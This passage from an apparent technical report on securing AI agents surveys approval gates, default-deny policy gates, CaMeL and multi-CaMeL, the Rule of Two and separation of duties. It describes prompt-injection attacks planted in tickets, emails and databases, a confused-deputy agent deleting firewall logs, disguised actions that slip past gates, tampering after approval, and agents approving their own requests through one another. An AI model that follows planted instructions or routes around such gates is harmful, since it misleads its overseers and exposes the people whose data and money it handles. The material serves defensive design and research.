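| Restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and versions | A new version of the refund tool stays unavailable until someone has checked it |
| Check permission at every use | The agent can't issue a refund at noon on the strength of a check at nine o'clock |
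| Let people decide which actions need approval | The company sets a limit of €100 for refunds without approval, and the agent can't change it |
| Stop and escalate when uncertain | If two customers have the same name, the agent passes the case to a clerk |
| Prevent agents from changing their own permissions | The agent can ask for access to another database but can't grant it |

The agencies illustrate the second recommendation with an agent that handles support requests. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent's old permissions still let it reach functions for managing accounts. From there the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check for each request could have blocked access to the account functions, but only if the rules considered who was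 behind the request.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's machines. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agent is a confused deputy because it used its own permissions to do something the employee had no permission to do. The agencies would give the agent narrower permissions, keep it from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

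An agent told to stop when it is uncertain may carry on when it should stop, because it may be confident and wrong. The agencies note that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, and not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The payments service would do better to choose stopping conditions that ordinary software can detect, such as a missing record, an error from a tool, an amount above the limit or a request that no rule covers.

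Stopping can also leave a job half done. If the agent is moving 1,000 customer records and stops after 600, the company has two incomplete databases. The agencies recommend ways to reverse an agent's changes and return to a known good state, and they advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The payments service could have the agent copy the records and delete the originals only after the copy has been checked.

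The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and deny lists, which can supplement an approved list of tools but not replace it. The agencies offer no measurements of how well their recommendations work and concede that methods for testing agents are still immature.

### How two coding agents started out

Coding agents edit a programmer's files and run commands, so they need more access than most. In late 2025 two of the best-known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had quite different defaults according to their makers' documentation:

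| | Claude Code | Codex, in a project with a saved history of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing files | Asked first, and only inside the folder where the user had started it | Allowed inside the project folder; asked first elsewhere |
| Running commands | Asked first, except for some that only read | Allowed inside a sandbox; asked first to go outside it |
| Network access | Asked before fetching a web page, and blocked some common download commands | Off for commands unless the user permitted it |

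Both companies change these settings often, so a buyer should check the current version. Claude Code relied mainly on an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's decision. An approved command ran with the user's own permissions unless the user had turned on an optional sandbox. Codex relied mainly on a sandbox that the operating system enforced, which limited the damage a command could do even if nobody had read it.

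Both products let the agent read files freely. This is risky if the agent can also connect to the internet, because it could then leak a file of passwords. With the network off, a prompt injection may still get the agent to read the file, but the agent has no easy way to send it anywhere.

### What replaced constant approval

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But a long run of harmless requests tempts users to stop reading them, and people who approve payments face the same temptation.

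Many users stop approving individual actions. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This approach suits programmers who can undo a bad edit, but it wouldn't suit refunds, because the customer may have spent the money by the time anyone interrupts.

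Vendors have responded by having agents ask for permission less often. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that could not reach anything important. In March 2026 it added a mode in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

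A reviewing model that misses one bad action in six may still be better than a person who approves everything. But it is a poor substitute for a sandbox, because an attacker can try different wordings until one gets past it. A company could use the sandbox for routine work, have the model review moderately risky requests, and ask people to review only the few actions that are damaging and hard to reverse.

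### OpenClaw's disputed default

People run OpenClaw, the agent whose plugin scan could fail open, on their own computers or servers and control it through chat apps. Its gateway, the program that receives their messages, gives access to whatever the agent can reach. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that researchers found tens of thousands of gateways exposed to the internet. According to Techzine, the security company's explanation was that OpenClaw listened on every network address by default, when it should have accepted connections only from the machine it runs on.

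The project's documentation gives a different default. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer. In a container, a package that runs a program with its own files and network settings, the gateway listens on every address unless the administrator changes the setting. If it listened only within the container, outside connections could not reach it. OpenClaw's *Security* lists the container setting as a deliberate exception to the product's "conservative defaults".

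The default therefore depends on how someone installs OpenClaw today, so it is wrong to describe every copy as exposed or every copy as private. Even a container that listens on every address may be unreachable from the internet, because reachability also depends on the surrounding network.

OpenClaw has changed its defaults since the researchers scanned it, so the current documentation doesn't establish how it behaved then. In the notes for a test release at the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) announced that a failed security scan would now block a plugin from being installed. To install the plugin anyway, the user must add the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`. The name serves the same purpose as React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

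Published counts of exposed gateways also differ:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Techzine, on SecurityScorecard's first search | 24,034 | Gateways that the researchers found by page title |
| Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* | 40,214 | Gateways in the same study at a later date, on 28,663 network addresses |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, by the security firm Hunt.io | 17,470 | Gateways that a separate team identified |

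Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers counted and what they counted. SecurityScorecard's total rose while the study was under way. Its report came out on 9 February 2026 with a public dashboard that refreshed every 15 minutes, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), so two journalists could quote different totals on the same day. Counting addresses instead of gateways lowers the figure by more than a quarter.

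Estimates of the share of vulnerable gateways also differ. Infosecurity Magazine put it at 63%, while SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% on its own page. Neither figure describes OpenClaw users in general, because the scans could find only exposed gateways.

The counts also don't show that the default caused the exposure. Hunt.io found that 98.6% of the gateways it counted were on cloud or hosting services, and concluded that most were intentional server installations rather than desktop copies exposed by accident. About 47% used OpenClaw's standard port, so a person or an installation script had apparently changed at least one network setting on the rest. An administrator who wanted to reach the agent remotely might have opened the gateway whatever the default was.

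For administrators who open OpenClaw's gateway to a wider address, the most important default is that it now refuses to start unless it has a password, a secret token or a trusted login service in front of it. It also rejects blank passwords and the example values printed in the documentation. But OpenClaw warns that anyone with the shared token has full control of the gateway, including the power to approve the agent's requests. Someone who steals the token could give the agent a harmful task and then approve it.

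### When a pause doesn't pause everything

An approval gate is useful only if the action waits for the decision. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five have an approval gate before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, prompts a person for feedback only after a tool has run.

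In all five frameworks with an approval gate, another action could run during the pause. A framework may run several actions at once within a step, and the gate pauses only its own branch. Suppose an agent at the payments service decides to close a customer's account and email the customer that it is closed. The framework pauses the closure for approval but still sends the email. If the supervisor then rejects the closure, the customer will already have received a false message.

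A faster supervisor wouldn't help, because the other action finishes before the supervisor receives the request for a decision. Khan showed this using small fixed programs instead of a language model, varying only the control under test. In a further test on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. The defect is therefore narrow and predictable, which should make it easier to repair.

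Khan then let four language models choose the actions. Each model worked through three tasks 100 times on LangGraph:

| Model | Runs in which an action took place during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The total is 18%, but a company should not expect that rate in ordinary use, because Khan chose the three tasks that had produced the problem most often in earlier tests. On a separate set of retail and airline tasks, two models mostly made changes one at a time. Of 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, none combined such an action with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two important changes into one batch 9 times. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, none of which described an action running while somebody was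 deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice when this happens, since someone who clicks "reject" has little reason to check whether the action ran anyway.

The models in these tests are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may combine actions more often or less. That uncertainty is a reason to repair the frameworks, because a company can't base a safety control on a model's tendency to take one action at a time, especially when an attacker may be able to change that tendency. In another test, Khan planted a malicious instruction in a support ticket. In all 121 runs where a model followed it and combined the actions, the attacker's refund went through during the pause.

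In both versions of LangGraph, an action just before the pause could run again when the agent resumed. In several frameworks, an action could also finish after the user cancelled the run or its time limit passed. Khan describes these as mismatches between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action with an outside effect must pass through. It follows four rules:

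- Hold an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- Keep refusing an action that someone has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- Release each action only once.
- After a user cancels a run, refuse everything that still arrives from it.

The framework may still start the second action too early, but the action now waits at the gate. None of the 1,200 runs with SoundGate leaked, and the gate added about a millisecond to each change. A framework could also avoid the leak by running important actions one at a time, but that would slow the agent down.

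SoundGate depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool action must pass through the gate. If a programmer adds a tool and forgets to connect it, that tool can act without approval. Khan therefore has the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, and the programmer learns of the mistake. Tools can also cause harm by writing to shared files or passing data to other programs on the same machine, so the operating system needs to limit those routes too.

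### What strict defaults cost

Default deny protects an agent's owner only if the agent can still do its job. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured both the protection and the agent's ability to do its job, using a policy gate that checks each proposed action against written rules. The gate, LeanGuard, follows default deny and fails closed if the information a rule needs is missing or malformed. It never accepts text the agent has read as evidence, so a note claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect. The customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once.

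They tested five small language models from the Qwen family on two sets of tasks. For the first set, covering retail, airline and telecom customer service, they wrote rules to match what the agents were supposed to do. For the second, which includes deliberate attacks, they let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
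|---|---|---|
| **Rules written for the job** | | |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden actions carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| **Read-only access** | | |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks through planted text that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

The agents completed fewer tasks under rules written for the job, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. They failed at most of their ordinary work when they had read-only access. LeanGuard stopped 15,291 actions during ordinary tasks in six of the seven subject areas, and 9,431 of them (61.7%) lacked authority or approval. LeanGuard was correctly enforcing a policy that withheld permissions the tasks required, so an agent asked to book a trip had no permission to book anything.

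The telecom results support this explanation. Ordinary telecom tasks rarely required the agent to change anything, and agents completed 75.3% of them with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and legal work, read-only agents completed no ordinary tasks. How many ordinary tasks default deny blocks depends mostly on how well the allow list fits the job. Read-only access is a sensible starting point for an agent that answers questions, but the owner of an agent that issues refunds should expect to write some rules before it is useful.

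Explaining refusals helped the agents, as better error messages helped human administrators. When LeanGuard told the agent which rule it had broken and gave a hint, the number of blocked actions fell from 983 to 719. The number of times agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action rose from 34 to 48. When refusals came without an explanation, the share of tasks completed fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Attackers can also learn from detailed refusals, so the explanation should name the missing requirement without revealing how to fake it.

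LeanGuard also refused 5,792 actions because it couldn't determine their effects. Almost half were general commands typed as text, which coding agents use routinely. A sandbox is more practical for these commands because the operating system can limit their effects without interpreting them.

A gate on actions has little effect on harm caused by what the agent says in its reply. Some attacks were designed only to make the agent tell a customer something false or ask for card details under a pretext. They succeeded in 41.0% of cases without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

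### Robots and safe ways to stop

Refusing an action can be unsafe when software controls a machine. A robot that stops might be blocking a fire exit, or its arm might be pressing against a person. The gate's designer has to decide which movements the robot can still make after a refusal.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. Before the robot starts, an operator signs a digital description of the job that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and time. In the paper's example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, it reads a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, but it can't change the signed destination, so the robot has to stop or ask the operator for a new instruction. A second gate separately checks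 that each movement is physically safe.

In ordinary work, AuthGuard-R fails closed. An expired job, a missing field, an out-of-date reading or a crash in the checking software all lead to refusal. Chepuri and Srivastava add a short list of emergency actions that the owner authorises in advance under a separate policy:

- stop moving
- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- call for a person's help.

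Each action should be available only under specific conditions. A robot arm should release force if it is pressing on someone, but not if it is holding a heavy box above them. Conditions also make it harder for an attacker to keep a robot idle with false warnings. Chepuri and Srivastava found a missing condition in their own tests. They had meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but had left the battery condition out of the policy, so the gate accepted an unnecessary return. After they added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

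They also warn that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not start taking commands directly from the language model. The emergency actions therefore have to work without the model, and preferably without the network.

The experiments tested the gate's decisions, not the emergency actions, and no robot moved. In 240 attempts to mislead two language models, the models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the gate blocked every one. It is still unclear whether the four emergency actions are enough for a real hospital or factory.

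A check before each movement also misses changes that happen after the gate has approved the route, such as someone stepping into a robot's path. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, added software that monitors each movement and can interrupt or reverse it. In 1,000 simulated trials, the share of cases in which a robot carried on unsafely after conditions had changed fell from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of attempts to recover succeeded. Because the software didn't prevent every unsafe movement, people working nearby would also need an emergency stop button that doesn't depend on it.

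## Can duties be divided among AI agents?

A policy gate limits what a deceived agent can do. A company can also split the agent's work, as it splits a purchase among several employees, so that no single piece of planted text can steer the whole task. Designers have tried separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, preventing any one session from combining private data, untrusted text and outside actions, and assigning proposing, approving, executing and auditing to different components. Adding agents is easy, but copies of the same model may not provide an independent check on each other.

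### A model that plans and a model that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described an early design that uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text that a stranger may have written, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

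Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` and displays to the user. The privileged model, which is the one that can act, receives only the two variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it.

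Willison allowed the quarantined model to answer the privileged model directly in one case, when the answer has to come from a fixed list, such as "complaint" or "invoice", because the controller can check that it does. He later described another team's design that uses the same idea. An agent looking for this month's invoices gives each file to a separate sub-agent, which may reply only yes or no. A malicious file might be wrongly sent to the accounts department, but it can't pass an instruction to the main agent.

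Willison called the two-model proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### One email task in CaMeL

The proposal also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 and closed with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

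```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", message)
send_email(to = address, text = "A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

A program called an interpreter runs these lines in order. On the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tools. The planning model wrote the program before anything opened the email, and the program has no step for forwarding.

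A subtler attacker could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Under the 2023 design, the assistant would then send the reminder to the attacker. If the user had asked it to send Bob a confidential document, the attacker would receive the document.

CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with its source. The email came from outside, so `address`, which the quarantined model took from it, is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, describes this policy as a Python function. The policy for `send_email` might accept only recipients the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar task mathematically and also finds that a planted instruction can't change the subject or text of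 the message, but that the address remains untrusted.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies. If they are too strict, the interpreter will keep asking the user about unknown addresses, and the user may start approving them without looking.

### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested their system, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email and banking, and a set of planted attacks. The revised version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

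Other teams have found larger losses. In *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, an agent built on the model Qwen3-max completed 66.3% of harmless tasks without CaMeL and 43.1% with it, while the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes another rival, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

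Rivals may not tune CaMeL as carefully as its designers did, but some loss comes from the design itself. The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the email says Bob has changed jobs and links to a new contact page, an ordinary agent can follow the link, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it.

The perfect score on AgentDojo also depends on the attacks in that benchmark. In the ToolFence paper's tests, 35.2% of attacks that develop over many steps succeeded against CaMeL and 29.4% against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% against an undefended agent.

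### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly use an orchestrator agent to assign jobs to specialised agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group.

The researchers built a system from an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, and ran CaMeL on all three. The user asked the system to send Julie, a colleague, a summary of some job applicants' details on the messaging service Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

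The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the contents of the database as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. The orchestrator then asked the notification agent to send Julie a summary, and pasted the summary into the request. Because the notification agent treats everything the orchestrator sends as its user's instructions, it followed the planted instruction in the summary, adding a step to its plan and emailing the applicants' details to the outsider.

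Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-off into an instruction and data. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool. The data travels separately with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read it. The interpreter enforces these rules, so the protection doesn't depend on the orchestrator following them.

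The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected, and none with protected hand-offs. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to zero against GPT-5.5. However, the attacks were fixed, so GPT-5.5 might not resist an attacker who adapts.

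The 0.2% amounts to about nine successful attacks, all of which went through a hand-off. The benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit hand-offs, so an attacker who knew about the weakness would probably succeed more often.

The separation reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a second benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Protecting the hand-offs lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

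Multi-CaMeL still relies on the interpreter's labels, which can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets `approved` to true, then changes it to false only if the sender of an email reports a problem. If the sender reports none, `approved` stays true and keeps its trusted label, even though the sender in effect chose its value.

### The Rule of Two

A designer can separate some dangers without a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

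- **A:** it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get text to the agent, data worth stealing and a way to send that data out. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to forward the contents of the inbox. The designer can stop the attack by removing any one of these three. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, work in a test account that contains nothing private, or write to new recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

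An agent may exchange one property for another during a session if the change is permanent. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection when it opens the company's internal records. The connection must stay off because an instruction from a web page could still be in the agent's memory. When a job needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

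The agent that handles complaints at the payments service needs all three properties, because it reads complaints from strangers, looks up payment records, and issues refunds. The company could have one agent read the complaint and the records, and another issue the refund. But if the reading agent describes the refund in free text, it can pass on an instruction planted in the complaint, so the two sessions together still have all three properties. Limiting the reading agent to a form with only a payment number and an amount is much safer. An attacker might still influence the amount, so the gate should refuse any refund larger than the original payment.

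Meta supports the rule with reasoning and examples but gives no measurements. It warns that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in an agent's replies.

### Roles for agents

Agents can also divide a task by role. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and an expiry date for any delegated permission. Their guidance doesn't describe these roles further, but the names suggest that one agent plans and assigns the work, another gathers information, and another acts. The agencies recommend approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when the stakes are high.

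The agencies use the example of a purchasing agent to show the danger of skipping this. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

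Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing when an agent both investigates a problem and repairs it. It also warns that permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may pass a review of each connection, yet be able to combine them in ways nobody authorised.

### Jing's four roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how much protection dividing duties by role provides. A language-model planner proposes an action. A policy gate outside the model allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval and carries out the action, and an auditor later reviews the system's ledger of each step. Jing assumes that an attacker may control everything the planner proposes but can't alter the gate, its rules or the ledger.

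Each approval covers one exact action and works once. The gate calculates a digest of the file to be run, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The executor calculates it again just before running the file. If the planner gets approval for a harmless script and then edits it, the two digests differ and the executor refuses to run it.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the gate by disguising it, 31 attempts to tamper with an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 tests in which part of the system was broken. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, so the main results cover the other 117:

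| Configuration | Disguised actions permitted |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 actions that the gate had let through. Like the command filters discussed earlier, the gate had to interpret text that an attacker could rephrase, while the operating system dealt with the action itself. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would credit the division of roles with protection that came from the sandbox.

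In the tampering tests, checking the file's exact bytes raised the share of attempts that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It had no effect on the disguised actions, because nobody altered those after approval.

Jing calculated the 7.7% from predictions of how the sandbox would respond. On the real sandbox, Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions and got usable results from 66. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close partly by luck, since the prediction had picked out five different cases. One of the five that took effect deleted a file outside the agent's own folder, which revealed a gap in the sandbox that the prediction had missed. In a separate comparison of 88 actions, switching the sandbox off let through 45 that it had blocked.

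The system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate refused none of them, but it permitted work in some folders that the sandbox protected, so the sandbox stopped tasks the gate approved. An operator could probably avoid some of these refusals by making the gate's list of folders match the sandbox's.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Jing also tested what happens without a gate. Three models received an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each then judged 150 of the cases five times:

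| Who decided | Disguised actions permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Jing's system with the sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and the system were not tested on the same set of cases. The models were tested on a sample, and each of their results is the majority of five answers, while the system gave one answer per case.

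Jing also counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra's 100% therefore doesn't mean that it tried to carry out every dangerous action. It asked for confirmation in 32.7% of the 150 cases, and an attentive person could have refused the dangerous requests. The difference between roughly 90% and 8% is too large to come only from the choice of cases, but it applies to unsupervised agents.

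### Four defects that the design review missed

Jing found four defects by running the tests, and none by reviewing the design:

- A programming error made the gate refuse two kinds of request every time, which looked like extra caution.
- Records disappeared when several processes wrote to the ledger at once. With two writers the ledger lost 9.66% of them, and with eight it lost 31.32%.
- The gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a script altered after approval deleted a decoy file.
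- An approval remained valid after use.

The faulty approvals undermined the separation of duties, because a planner that can change or repeat an action after approval hardly needs to deceive the approver. The missing records would have misled the auditor, who can review only what the ledger contains. Jing repaired all four flaws. A company that divides duties among agents should therefore test the hand-offs by attacking them, using a decoy file whose loss would do no harm.

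Other designs also limit an approval to one exact action. If a user asks a ToolFence agent to pay $100 to the company BillPay, the gate creates a single-use permission for that recipient and amount. A planted instruction to pay someone else would not match that permission.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a system should issue and use up such permissions. In each of 100 trials, the system received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues work at a security company and tested only a small demonstration program, but the test covers a mistake that is easy to make. A gate that checks whether a permission is unused and only later marks it as used can let two payments through.

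### Is a second model an independent approver?

Fixed rules can't judge whether a customer deserves a refund, so a company may want a second model to approve what the first proposes. The second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with the human approvers in the common-cause calculation.

Research suggests that different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Dividing duties between models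 from different suppliers may therefore help less than a company would expect.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. In the same study, models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

A model may be an even worse judge of its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but when they were wrong, they were also more likely to favour their own wrong answers. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the bias.

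These three studies used older models and mostly tested them on questions and written answers, not on approving payments or commands. They don't show what share of the errors made by a company's own approvers would coincide, but they are a good reason not to assume the share is small.

Requiring three approvals adds little if each approver permits nearly everything. In Jing's results, Claude Opus 5 stopped six of the 59 disguised actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stopped three and GPT-6 Astra stopped none, so at least 50 got past all three. Independent errors would have let through almost the same number (0.898 × 0.949 × 1 × 59 ≈ 50), so these totals aren't enough to tell whether the models' errors were correlated.

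Two models can also fail together because they read the same text. If the approver sees the whole complaint, an attacker can plant an instruction in it for the approver as well. The company can reduce this risk by showing the approver only the user's request, the exact action and the relevant records. ToolFence uses an isolated reviewing model only for actions that the fixed rules don't cover, and the model's approval creates one narrow permission.

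A model's answer can also change from one attempt to the next. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the models in Jing's tests gave consistent answers across five runs in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. An agent could exploit this by resubmitting a refused request, so the gate should record each refusal, as Khan's SoundGate does.

### Approval in a circle

A good approver doesn't help if the request can return to the agent that made it for approval. Jing quotes an analysis by the risk-management company Kovrr, which argues that separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, whereas "Agents can, by routing through each other."

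Suppose the payments service has a refund agent and an accounts agent, and neither may approve its own request. Because of an instruction planted in a complaint, the refund agent concludes that a customer is owed €5,000. It asks the accounts agent to correct the customer's balance. The accounts agent decides that this requires a refund and requests one. The request needs an approver other than the accounts agent, so the system sends it to the refund agent, which approves it.

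The log shows that one agent made the request and another approved it, but in effect the refund agent did both. A dishonest clerk would need a willing accomplice to do this, whereas the accounts agent could be working as intended.

An agent that can create other agents can, in effect, approve its own requests. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent and asks it for approval, the system may record two agents even though both follow the same instructions.

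To prevent this, the gate has to consider everyone who handled the request and not only the agent that submitted it:

```
chain = every agent that started, passed on or changed the request
refuse if the approver is in the chain
refuse if an agent in the chain created the approver
refuse if the approver shares a credential with an agent in the chain
if the amount is above €1,000, also require a named person's approval
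```

Ordinary software should enforce these rules rather than a model, because a planted instruction could cause a model to make an exception. The software also needs to identify the agents reliably. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, refusing any agent not listed in a trusted register, and recording each delegation with an expiry time. Microsoft warns that when several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which one acted. It also advises each service to check an agent's authority itself, since an orchestrator misled by another agent will pass the mistake on.

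A different model with its own credentials and its own source of information makes a better approver than a copy of the agent that made the request. But Jing didn't test colluding agents, so the 7.7% doesn't show how well these remedies would work against them.

A supervisor should decide on large refunds, and the approval gate has to block every related action until then, which some gates fail to do. The supervisor also needs information from outside the chain. A supervisor who reads a summary written by the refund agent is relying on a single source, as the Bybit signers did when they relied on one web page. The gate should display the exact recipient and amount, along with the customer's original complaint and the payment record from the database.
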